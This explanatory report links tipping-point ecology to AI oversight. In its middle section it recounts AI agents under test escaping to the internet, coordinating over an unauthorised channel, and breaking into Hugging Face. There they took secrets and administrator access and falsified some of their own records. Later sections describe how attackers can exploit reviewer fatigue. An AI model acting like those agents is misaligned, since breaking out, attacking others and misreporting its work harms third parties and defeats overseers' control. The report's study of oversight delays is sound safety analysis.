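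Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, replaces the quantities in the two brackets with their logarithms:

dX/dt = gX(ln K − ln X)(ln X − ln a)

This version has the same stable states and the same threshold, but it also has an exact solution when a changes over time. The trick is to follow W = 1/(ln K − ln X) instead of X. W is zero when the population is extinct and grows without limit as the population approaches K. It obeys a linear equation,

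dW/dt = g(W ln(K/a) − 1)

and solving this shows that the population dies out if

g ∫ exp(−g ∫ ln(K/a) du) ds > 1/ln(K/X₀)

The inner integral runs from 0 to s and the outer one over all future time. The left side depends only on the path of the threshold, and the right side only on the initial population, X₀. Yoshioka points out that the threshold's accumulated effect decides the outcome, so a population can survive a short period below the threshold.

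Anyone can find the critical rate for a particular case by choosing a path for the threshold and varying its speed until the two sides of the test are equal, although the test gives no formula for the rate. With g and K set to 1 and the threshold rising from 0.1 to 0.9 at a constant percentage rate, a population that starts at 0.4 survives if the rise takes longer than about 2.4 units of time. One that starts at 0.2 needs about 3.7 units. Both start well above the threshold and would recover fully if it stayed at 0.1, but a faster rise overtakes them before they have finished recovering.

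A population that starts at K survives no matter how fast the threshold rises, because K does not change. In this model, the population therefore tips only if a shock reduces it and conditions then deteriorate rapidly before it has recovered.

Yoshioka fits the model to membership of Japan's inland fishing cooperatives instead of fish. Membership rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983, then fell to 213,000 by 2023. The threshold in the fitted model represents how unattractive membership has become. The model predicts that the last member will leave in 2051, while an earlier statistical forecast by Nakamura put that date at 2035 or 2036. The fitted curve stays within 8% of the recorded membership, but it has seven adjustable parameters and only 12 counts to match, and the threshold's fitted lower limit is far less than one person. The records also cannot show whether the cooperatives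 would have survived a slower change. They are therefore weak evidence that the decline was rate-induced.

### Predators that decline too slowly

In Hennessy and colleagues' model of slow-changing predators and fast-breeding prey, the ecosystem can tip without an earlier shock. As the habitat deteriorates, it supports fewer predators, but the predators take time to die off. If it deteriorates too fast, there are too many predators for the remaining prey. The prey fall below their minimum viable population and die out, and the predators starve.

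In the example with a critical rate of about 0.019, the number of prey the habitat can support falls by about a quarter. At a rate of 0.01, the decline takes about 23 average predator lifetimes, and both species survive. At 0.03, it would take about eight, and both species die out.

That critical rate comes from an approximate formula:

r = (1 − A)(2 − A)δ/2

A is the minimum size of the prey population as a share of its size at equilibrium, and δ is the habitat's initial distance from the conditions in which coexistence would be unstable. In the example, A is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. A more accurate version of the formula, which agrees well with simulations, gives a critical rate of 0.021. The critical rate rises roughly in proportion to δ and falls as A increases. With A at 0.8, the more accurate version gives only 0.0064.

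An earlier model by Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel left out the minimum population size. Its populations also crashed when the habitat deteriorated too quickly, but they recovered after falling to unrealistically low numbers. Rapid deterioration causes the crash in both models, but only the Allee effect makes it permanent. Similarly, an overwhelmed institution might be able to rebuild, or it might have lost something it needs to do so, such as its last experienced staff.

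### Networks that help their members adapt

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, study many systems that depend on one another. In their model, each system is adapted to certain outside conditions, and L is the gap between those conditions and the actual ones. If the outside conditions change at a steady rate r, the gap and the system's state x obey

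dL/dt = r − αL

dx/dt = 1 − x² − L²

The first equation is the linear follower again, with the system's rate of adaptation, α, as the strength of correction. The gap settles at r/α. In the second equation, x has a stable value of √(1 − L²) and a threshold at −√(1 − L²), which merge when the gap reaches 1. If the gap stays above 1, the system collapses. A single system therefore tips if conditions keep changing faster than α. Here the margin comes from the equations instead of being assumed.

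Each system is a node in the network and gets its ability to adapt, α, from its neighbours. A healthy neighbour contributes one unit, a weakened one less and a collapsed one nothing. A node's α is the sum of these contributions divided by the average number of links per node.

Suppose that nodes have four links on average and that conditions change at a rate of 0.7, as in one of the paper's examples. A node with two links has an α of at most 0.5, so its gap grows toward 1.4 and it collapses. A hub with eight healthy neighbours has an α of 2 and a gap of only 0.35. But if six of those neighbours collapse, the hub's α also drops to 0.5 and it collapses too. Poorly connected nodes therefore tip first because they have few neighbours to help them, and well-connected nodes tip later, after losing most of theirs.

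Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated 30 networks of 1,000 nodes each. Above a critical rate, every node in every network collapsed. In a narrow range just below that rate, only some networks collapsed.

The order of collapse follows almost directly from the assumption that links help a node adapt. The simulations add evidence that the hubs' advantage doesn't keep them from collapsing. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections may also spread shocks, which could make well-connected nodes tip sooner. Both effects are plausible among AI regulators. Small agencies might depend on larger ones for test results and expertise, but if every agency relied on the same flawed test, they could all miss the same danger.

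### The claim about AI

Vasconcelos and colleagues include AI in a list of possible rate-induced transitions. In a single paragraph, they argue that AI development outpaces regulators and society's ability to adapt "by many orders of magnitude", and that the harm could greatly exceed the benefits. They don't apply their model to AI or give data on the size of this gap. If AI systems improve from month to month and laws take years, a gap of one or two orders of magnitude is easier to defend.

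Vasconcelos and colleagues do not suggest what a regulator's margin would be or what would collapse beyond it. Their model also leaves out regulators' power to slow AI development. The paper is a source for the hypothesis that AI could abruptly outrun governance, but not evidence for it.

They acknowledge that scientists do not all accept the evidence for abrupt shifts in ecosystems and societies, partly because few studies have recorded both the changing conditions and the outcome. They say nobody has explicitly tested for rate-induced transitions even in forests, where rapid droughts have killed many trees.

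### A fast lever and a slow one

In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) used a simulated fishery, based on the lakes of northern Wisconsin, to test whether a warning could reach managers in time to prevent a collapse. According to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, the model grew out of a series of experiments on whole lakes.

Adult sport fish in the model eat smaller fish, which eat young sport fish. When the adults are plentiful, they protect their young by keeping the number of smaller fish low. If the adults become scarce, the smaller fish multiply and eat more of the young, so even fewer sport fish reach adulthood. Eventually the lake settles into a second stable state, in which the smaller fish dominate.

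Two human activities can cause this shift. Anglers remove adult sport fish, and people who build houses on the shore remove trees that would otherwise fall into the shallows and give young fish places to hide. Managers can reduce angling almost immediately but can restore the shoreline only gradually. Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports how much this difference in speed matters.

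| Cause of the shift | What managers can do | Latest time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Angling | Cut the catch quickly | Up to 10 years after the shift begins |
| Shoreline development | Restore habitat gradually | At least 45 years before the shift begins |

The warning signals in the study, such as larger fluctuations, were the kind researchers look for in the Atlantic. They increased strongly only once the shift had begun. Such a warning can leave managers up to ten years to act on angling, but it comes at least 45 years too late for shoreline development, even if they start restoring the habitat the same day.

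In Devitt's *Can nature's leading indicators presage environmental disaster?* (2009), a news article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Carpenter sums up the answer as "yes" if policy can change swiftly and "no" if there are delays. The delay can be in making a decision or in the last step of the oversight loop, the effect. More frequent meetings would help managers who are slow to limit angling, but they would not help much with the shoreline, where the bottleneck is the time trees take to grow.

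The fishery collapses because pressure on it crosses a threshold, so this is bifurcation-induced tipping, and the ten years are a safe overshoot. That figure is specific to the simulated lake. More generally, the value of a warning depends on the response, because the same signal can be early enough for one response and too late for another.

Overseers of AI agents can also act faster in some ways than in others. A company can revoke an agent's access within minutes, but may need months to train more reviewers, and a government may need years to write a technical standard. An alarm that goes off when agents start to misbehave is useful for revoking access, but training reviewers and writing standards have to begin earlier, based on a forecast or as a precaution. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010), which summarizes the study, similarly advises against waiting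 for evidence of harm before acting.

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock recommend that researchers identify the level of a warning signal at which managers should act, instead of only checking whether the signal is rising. A fixed level would also speed up the decision, because managers could agree in advance what to do when the signal reaches it.

### Slow damage and slow recovery

Measures that managers can adopt quickly may still take a long time to work. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six warning signals on a model of a lake in which excess nutrients can cause a lasting decline in water quality. Even rapid, intensive management could prevent the decline only if the signal came at least 20 years ahead. In real lakes, nutrients already in the soil and the lake bed can keep feeding algae long after people stop adding more.

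As in any overshoot, slow change in an ecosystem can also help its managers. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* gives the example of coral reefs, which managers can still rescue after tipping has begun if they act fairly quickly.

*The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) argues that people can reverse a regime shift as well as prevent one, and describes the shift as "a slippery slope" instead of a point of no return. In its simulation of a lake and the people around it, which draws on empirical data, late decisions and slow implementation can greatly prolong restoration. People who depend on the lake bear the damage until restoration is complete, so the possibility of reversing a shift is not a reason to wait.

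### Evidence from real lakes and fisheries

Ecologists have observed abrupt collapses in the wild, and sometimes warning signs before them, but the critical rates of Yoshioka, Hennessy and Vasconcelos come only from equations. None of the field studies below applied the same change at different speeds, so they do not identify a critical rate.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* reports the strongest evidence for warnings, an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. In the Wisconsin model, that would be early enough to cut angling but far too late to restore a shoreline. The researchers also knew which lake to watch because they were causing the shift.

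Commercial fishing records give a similar lead time but a less reliable signal. *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska* analyses 12 fisheries that collapsed. Across the group, catches began to vary more from place to place one to four years before the collapse, and this trend differed from the one in fisheries that did not collapse. But the increase was statistically significant in only four of the 12 when each was tested alone. Managers usually have to decide about one fishery at a time, and in most of these cases the signal would not have been clear.

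The best-known collapses are of cod. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* finds abrupt changes in the Western Baltic stock's breeding population, number of young fish and number of young per breeding adult. It concludes that overfishing tipped the stock into an unproductive state in the early 2000s, that climate change is helping to keep it there, and that fisheries management failed to protect it. This is evidence of a real threshold, although the cause was too much fishing rather than too rapid an increase in fishing.

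Cod stocks off eastern Canada collapsed in the early 1990s. Later analyses found that fluctuations had grown during the preceding decade, as theory predicts. But the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that Boettiger and Hastings showed these trends could not be distinguished from ordinary noise. The analysts had also chosen the records because they ended in a collapse, and searching such records can turn up patterns that are just as common where nothing went wrong. A company that looks for warning signs only in the logs of its past AI incidents runs the same risk, so it also needs to check how often those signs appeared in weeks when its agents behaved normally.

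## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see how much its agents could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, which led them to Hugging Face. Both companies have since published records timed to the minute, so the agents' speed can be compared with that of the people overseeing them.

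Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave an outside view of what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

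### From first contact to the last action

All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Most come from OpenAI's report, but 19:53 and 22:43 on 11 July and the time of the last action on 13 July come from Hugging Face's timeline, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents in the test reach the public internet |
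| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin to exchange messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents have full control of a server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents have administrator access to several groups of servers |
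| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
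| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, one of them asked others for help. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by the end of 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Some of this growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July. About 700 agents went on to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that at the height of the attack, more than nine in ten of the agents active in the channel quickly joined it.

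Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on the last day. On the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every 11 seconds. Of the total, 28% date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, although the total is often taken as the number of actions against the company. The records also don't cover everything the agents did. According to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company worked from logs on an outside computer that the agents had been using.

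The agents obtained Hugging Face's data a little over three days after reaching the internet. They then moved faster, running a command on one of its servers eleven and a half hours later, taking control of a whole server less than four hours after that, and gaining administrator access to several groups of servers in just under three more hours. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the time from a first foothold to full control as 4 hours and 53 minutes, which suggests that Hugging Face counts from an earlier moment than OpenAI does.

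Hugging Face's staff ended the attack, but it was already weakening by then, and they did not cause the whole drop in activity. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. They do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's records show the same decline, from 320 actions an hour on 11 July to 162 on 12 July and about 79 on 13 July.

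### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators date the start to 8 July, while Hugging Face's records begin at 02:28 on 9 July. Both can be right, because the agents spent their first day on OpenAI's side, where Hugging Face couldn't see them. Wijk and colleagues place the first message on the evening of 8 July, some hours after the time of 16:01 given in OpenAI's table. They also mention a less important channel that agents had set up about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI's time probably refers to that channel. Agents in unrelated training runs had used Hugging Face's site in May, but OpenAI has found no evidence of a link to the July attack.

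Hugging Face later corrected its wording about how long the attack lasted, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered activity lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside the company's systems for about two and a half of them. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) dates the start to "Thursday 8th" July, but 8 July was a Wednesday, and Hugging Face's first record is from Thursday 9 July.

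The accounts still differ on a few times and dates. Hugging Face says the agents were running commands on the outside computer at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI says 08:30. Hugging Face puts the wider administrator access at 22:43 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at around midnight. OpenAI's report says it first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. None of these differences is large enough to change the comparison that follows.

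### How long people took

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment by Hugging Face | First data taken, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 2 days 10 hours |
| Disclosure by Hugging Face | Last recovered action, 13 July | 16 July | 3 days |
| Detection by OpenAI | Agents reach the internet, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| First containment by OpenAI | Alert, 19 July | Staff begin to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
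| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | First data taken, 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Disclosure by OpenAI | Attribution, 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |
| Independent report | Last recovered action, 13 July | 26 August | 44 days |

The agents started on a Saturday. Within 18 hours of first obtaining data from Hugging Face, they had administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on Monday, 58 hours after they obtained that first data.

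Hugging Face's software detected the attack, but the company has not published when. Anzenna, a security company, says that Hugging Face's AI tools identified the attack by combining signals from several systems that were ambiguous on their own, but then failed to raise the priority of the alert, so nobody on call was paged. The 58 hours therefore include an unknown period after the software had detected the attack and before anyone knew about it. Hugging Face says that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

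OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, and almost six days after that attack ended. It picked up agents' activity in OpenAI's own internal systems, which they had turned to after Hugging Face shut them out, rather than the attack on Hugging Face.

Staff began to shut the test down five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying servers, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent finished its assigned test task.

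OpenAI took much longer to stop everything. It had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and it reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of internal models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model involved. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Which delay mattered

If OpenAI's staff had reacted instantly to the alert of 19 July, they would have protected OpenAI's own secrets but not Hugging Face, because the chances to prevent that attack had come earlier.

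In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and to agents using the channel, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know about the channel or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May.

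The test resumed on 7 July, after a repair closed the route the agents were known to have used to reach the internet. Agents had found another route and were back online by 12:06 a.m. on 8 July. Keeping the test closed until staff understood why agents kept getting out would have worked even if the staff had investigated slowly. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

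OpenAI also ran these tests without its existing monitoring software, which reads its models' written reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated from the first data taken, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents could have been on the internet for two days by then, but OpenAI would still have had ample time to stop the test.

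There are two reasons for caution about this claim. OpenAI improved its monitoring software after the attack using what it had learned about this behaviour, an advantage the software would not have had in July. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and staff who receive many false alarms may learn to dismiss them. Paging someone helps only if they act on the alert, and on 27 June someone had looked into an alert and let the test continue.

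OpenAI's new rules try to address that second weakness. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its software flagging something. For the most serious alerts, responders are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the attack, a test kept running unless a responder had a reason to stop it. At their 11 July pace, the agents could still take about 320 recorded actions in the full hour, but they needed much longer than that to gain full control of a server. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

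The cost of the extra monitoring is unclear. OpenAI says it is putting "significantly more compute resources" into it but gives no figure. The software must now cover every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI study some 1,300 agents' records and the messages from the channel, which gives a rough sense of what such reading costs. That sum covered repeated analyses and experiments, so a routine check of each run should be far cheaper.

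Hugging Face's slow response made the attack worse but did not cause it. If someone had been paged at the first command on 11 July and had cut off access within an hour, the agents would not have gained full control of a server. They would still have had the data they took that morning.

The delay in attribution mattered because only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it did not know that they were its own. Hugging Face could only shut them out of its own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its data was affected. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again, this time about stolen credentials, and the two companies shared what they had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Agents had been active inside OpenAI's network for most of the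 week since Hugging Face had cut them off.

The most important of these delays was the failure to act on the signals of May, June and early July, because OpenAI already had the information and the power to stop the test. The lack of monitoring was the second most important, because it deprived the company of another chance to intervene in the days before the break-in. Human reaction time determined how far the agents got once they were inside.

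This is not evidence of rate-induced tipping, which would require the response to weaken as the agents pulled further ahead. Nothing in the published records shows that. On 27 June the staff investigated and had time to decide, but their decision turned out to be wrong. The agents' speed made the mistake more serious. The group in the channel grew from one agent to more than 50 within a few hours, so it was doubling in about an hour or less. At that rate, the limit on delayed feedback would have given staff no more than about an hour and a half to respond if they removed agents gradually, though the limit did not apply to ending the whole test.

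Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The disclosure dates alone do not show how long each break-in went unnoticed, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's eleven days. At both companies, models could reach outside systems from a test environment that was meant to be closed off.

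### Analysing the attack with AI

Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done before it could be sure it had removed them. At one minute per action, a responder would have needed more than seven 40-hour weeks to review all 17,600 actions. The company instead gave the full log to AI agents, which put the events in order, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days.

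The AI-assisted analysis was more thorough as well as faster. According to noze's summary, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the AI-assisted analysis later recovered. A company that relied on the simple search could have left the other three quarters unchanged and still usable by an attacker.

The saving of days is Hugging Face's own estimate, because nobody analysed the same log by hand for comparison. It applies to the first reconstruction, not the whole investigation. The detailed timeline came out two weeks after the attack ended. Dubach recounts that Hugging Face corrected it on 30 July, changing its description of who had run the outside computer and softening a claim that the agents had obtained answers to the test.

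The analysis also started slowly. Hugging Face first turned to leading commercial models, but the investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. The company does not say how much time it lost. OpenAI had reduced its agents' tendency to refuse for the test, so they had not faced the same obstacle.

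On 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI (2026) announced in its first statement about the attack that it had given Hugging Face access to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not argue for removing the filters.

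Testing a model in advance doesn't guarantee that its analysis of a new attack is correct. Hugging Face could check parts of the reconstruction by comparing the recovered actions with its own server logs. But the volume of material made it impractical to analyze the attack by hand or to check the whole reconstruction that way.

Wijk and colleagues had more material but acknowledged the same problem. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with more than a thousand very long records of what individual agents had done and thought, and had to delegate much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". The software that sorted the agents' messages by purpose distinguished two of the categories so poorly that they merged them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification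 attempts it observed affected the logs that its own monitoring software reads.

A few misread messages would hardly change a count of 70,000, so the totals are probably reliable. Findings about why the agents acted depend more on how the AI read the messages. For example, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI said in its first statement that they were trying to get the solutions.

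## Human approval of coding agents' work

A coding agent writes software, runs commands on a computer and tests the results. People usually get two chances to stop its mistakes. Before running a command that could do damage, the agent can show its user a permission prompt and wait for an answer. Once the code is finished, the agent or its user submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. At either point, requests can pile up, and people can start approving them without reading them.

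### How a queue builds up

Suppose a team can review C requests an hour, and A new ones arrive in an average hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a request spends an average of

1/(C − A)

hours with the team, including the review itself. If C is 60, this gives:

| Requests per hour, A | Average time until a decision |
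|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 54 | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | Grows without limit |

A 9% increase in requests, from 54 to 59, makes the delay six times as long. At exactly 60, the team cannot keep up, because it loses working time whenever the queue is empty and has no spare capacity to make it up later.

This limit depends on how many requests arrive, not on how quickly that number rose. Like the security team's list of open attack methods, the queue shrinks again once arrivals fall below capacity, so overload alone doesn't create a threshold.

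Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which waiting times also depend on how much task lengths vary. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour to check, but 15% of the AI's drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes more than two hours to repair. AI still saves time on average, since a task takes 51 minutes including repairs. But if one task arrives every two hours, the average wait before anyone starts on it is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about three quarters of the time without it.

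### When load makes review worse

A long queue can also make people check less carefully, even if they aren't tired. Bartolucci and Vivo's ideal reviewer weighs the risk of an error in one draft against the delay that checking it causes for the others. The longer the queue, the higher the risk has to be before a check is worthwhile. In one of their examples, as risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens, the reviewer goes from checking any draft with at least an 11% chance of an error to checking only those with at least a 33% chance.

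If missed errors come back as extra work, the queue can have a threshold length above which it keeps growing. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the team still reviews 60 requests an hour and receives 54 new ones. When the queue is short, the reviewers are alert and only 5% of what they approve comes back for repair, so they permanently clear 57 requests an hour. When the queue is long, they are tired and 20% comes back, so they clear only 48. At 54 new requests an hour, a short queue therefore stays short but a long one keeps growing, and a single busy morning could push the team from the first state into the second. To recover, the company would have to cut new requests below 48 an hour, even though the team could handle 54 before.

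Short waiting times can mean that reviewers are keeping up with agents' requests or that they are approving everything unread. Many bad approvals never return to the queue, such as when a reviewer lets an agent publish a password. To find out whether its reviewers are still checking, a company has to measure how many dangerous requests they catch.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or a block. A program rates the risk of each action and sends those above a cut-off to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes at first. After a set number of reviews, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further one, until the reviewer catches only a fifth of the dangerous actions.

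| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to the human reviewer is worse than sending about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the reviewer tired after 25 reviews and the program sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When the program sent only 26%, the attack did not start to work until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

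No real person took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. It also depends on the workload, since a reviewer who could handle all 125 actions before tiring would do best by seeing every one. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and the program that rates the risk is weak on these deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages are not a guide for a real company. The simulation is more useful as an argument that each harmless prompt uses up attention the reviewer may need later for a dangerous one.

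### What people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with real people. Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code, and through a research company it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. (Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.)

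The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. If the testers had served as a second check on the classifier, they would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. The decline fits Turan's assumption about fatigue, but Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and Anthropic's fresh testers missed five dangerous commands out of six. If all testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%, so shorter sessions and more breaks would have solved little of the problem. Fatigue may also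 not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

The testers were probably less careful than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer is also more likely to notice a command that doesn't belong in a familiar project. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and real dangers are often harder to spot than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. The rate in everyday work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but developers would have to do several times better than the testers to match the classifier.

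Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, and its product is worth more to customers if it can work for hours without interrupting them. The study compares the classifier with ordinary users who click through prompts, which is an easy standard to beat. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

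The same post reports a less favorable result for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The sample is small and includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

Evidence from everyday use points the same way as the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

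### Prompts, plans and ways around them

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts a task. Most commands are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user might approve just as many prompts. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans and are willing to reject them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, because many rejections probably reflect a preference for a different design.

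Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. In practice, the alternative to automated review is therefore often no review. The burden of approval can also increase the number of unreviewed actions, which is the kind of feedback that lowers the critical rate in the prototype of rate-induced tipping.

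In an independent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, but those with greater concern did not consistently review actions more closely. For six of the seven types of action, developers in safety-critical fields reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The survey relies on developers' own accounts, so it doesn't show how many dangerous actions they approved.

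One explanation, from earlier research on security warnings, is that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it (recounted in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). A coding agent's prompts are also harder to judge than, say, a phone app's request to use the camera, because the developer has to work out what an unfamiliar command would do and whether the task calls for it.

### Reviewing finished code

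*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

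| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
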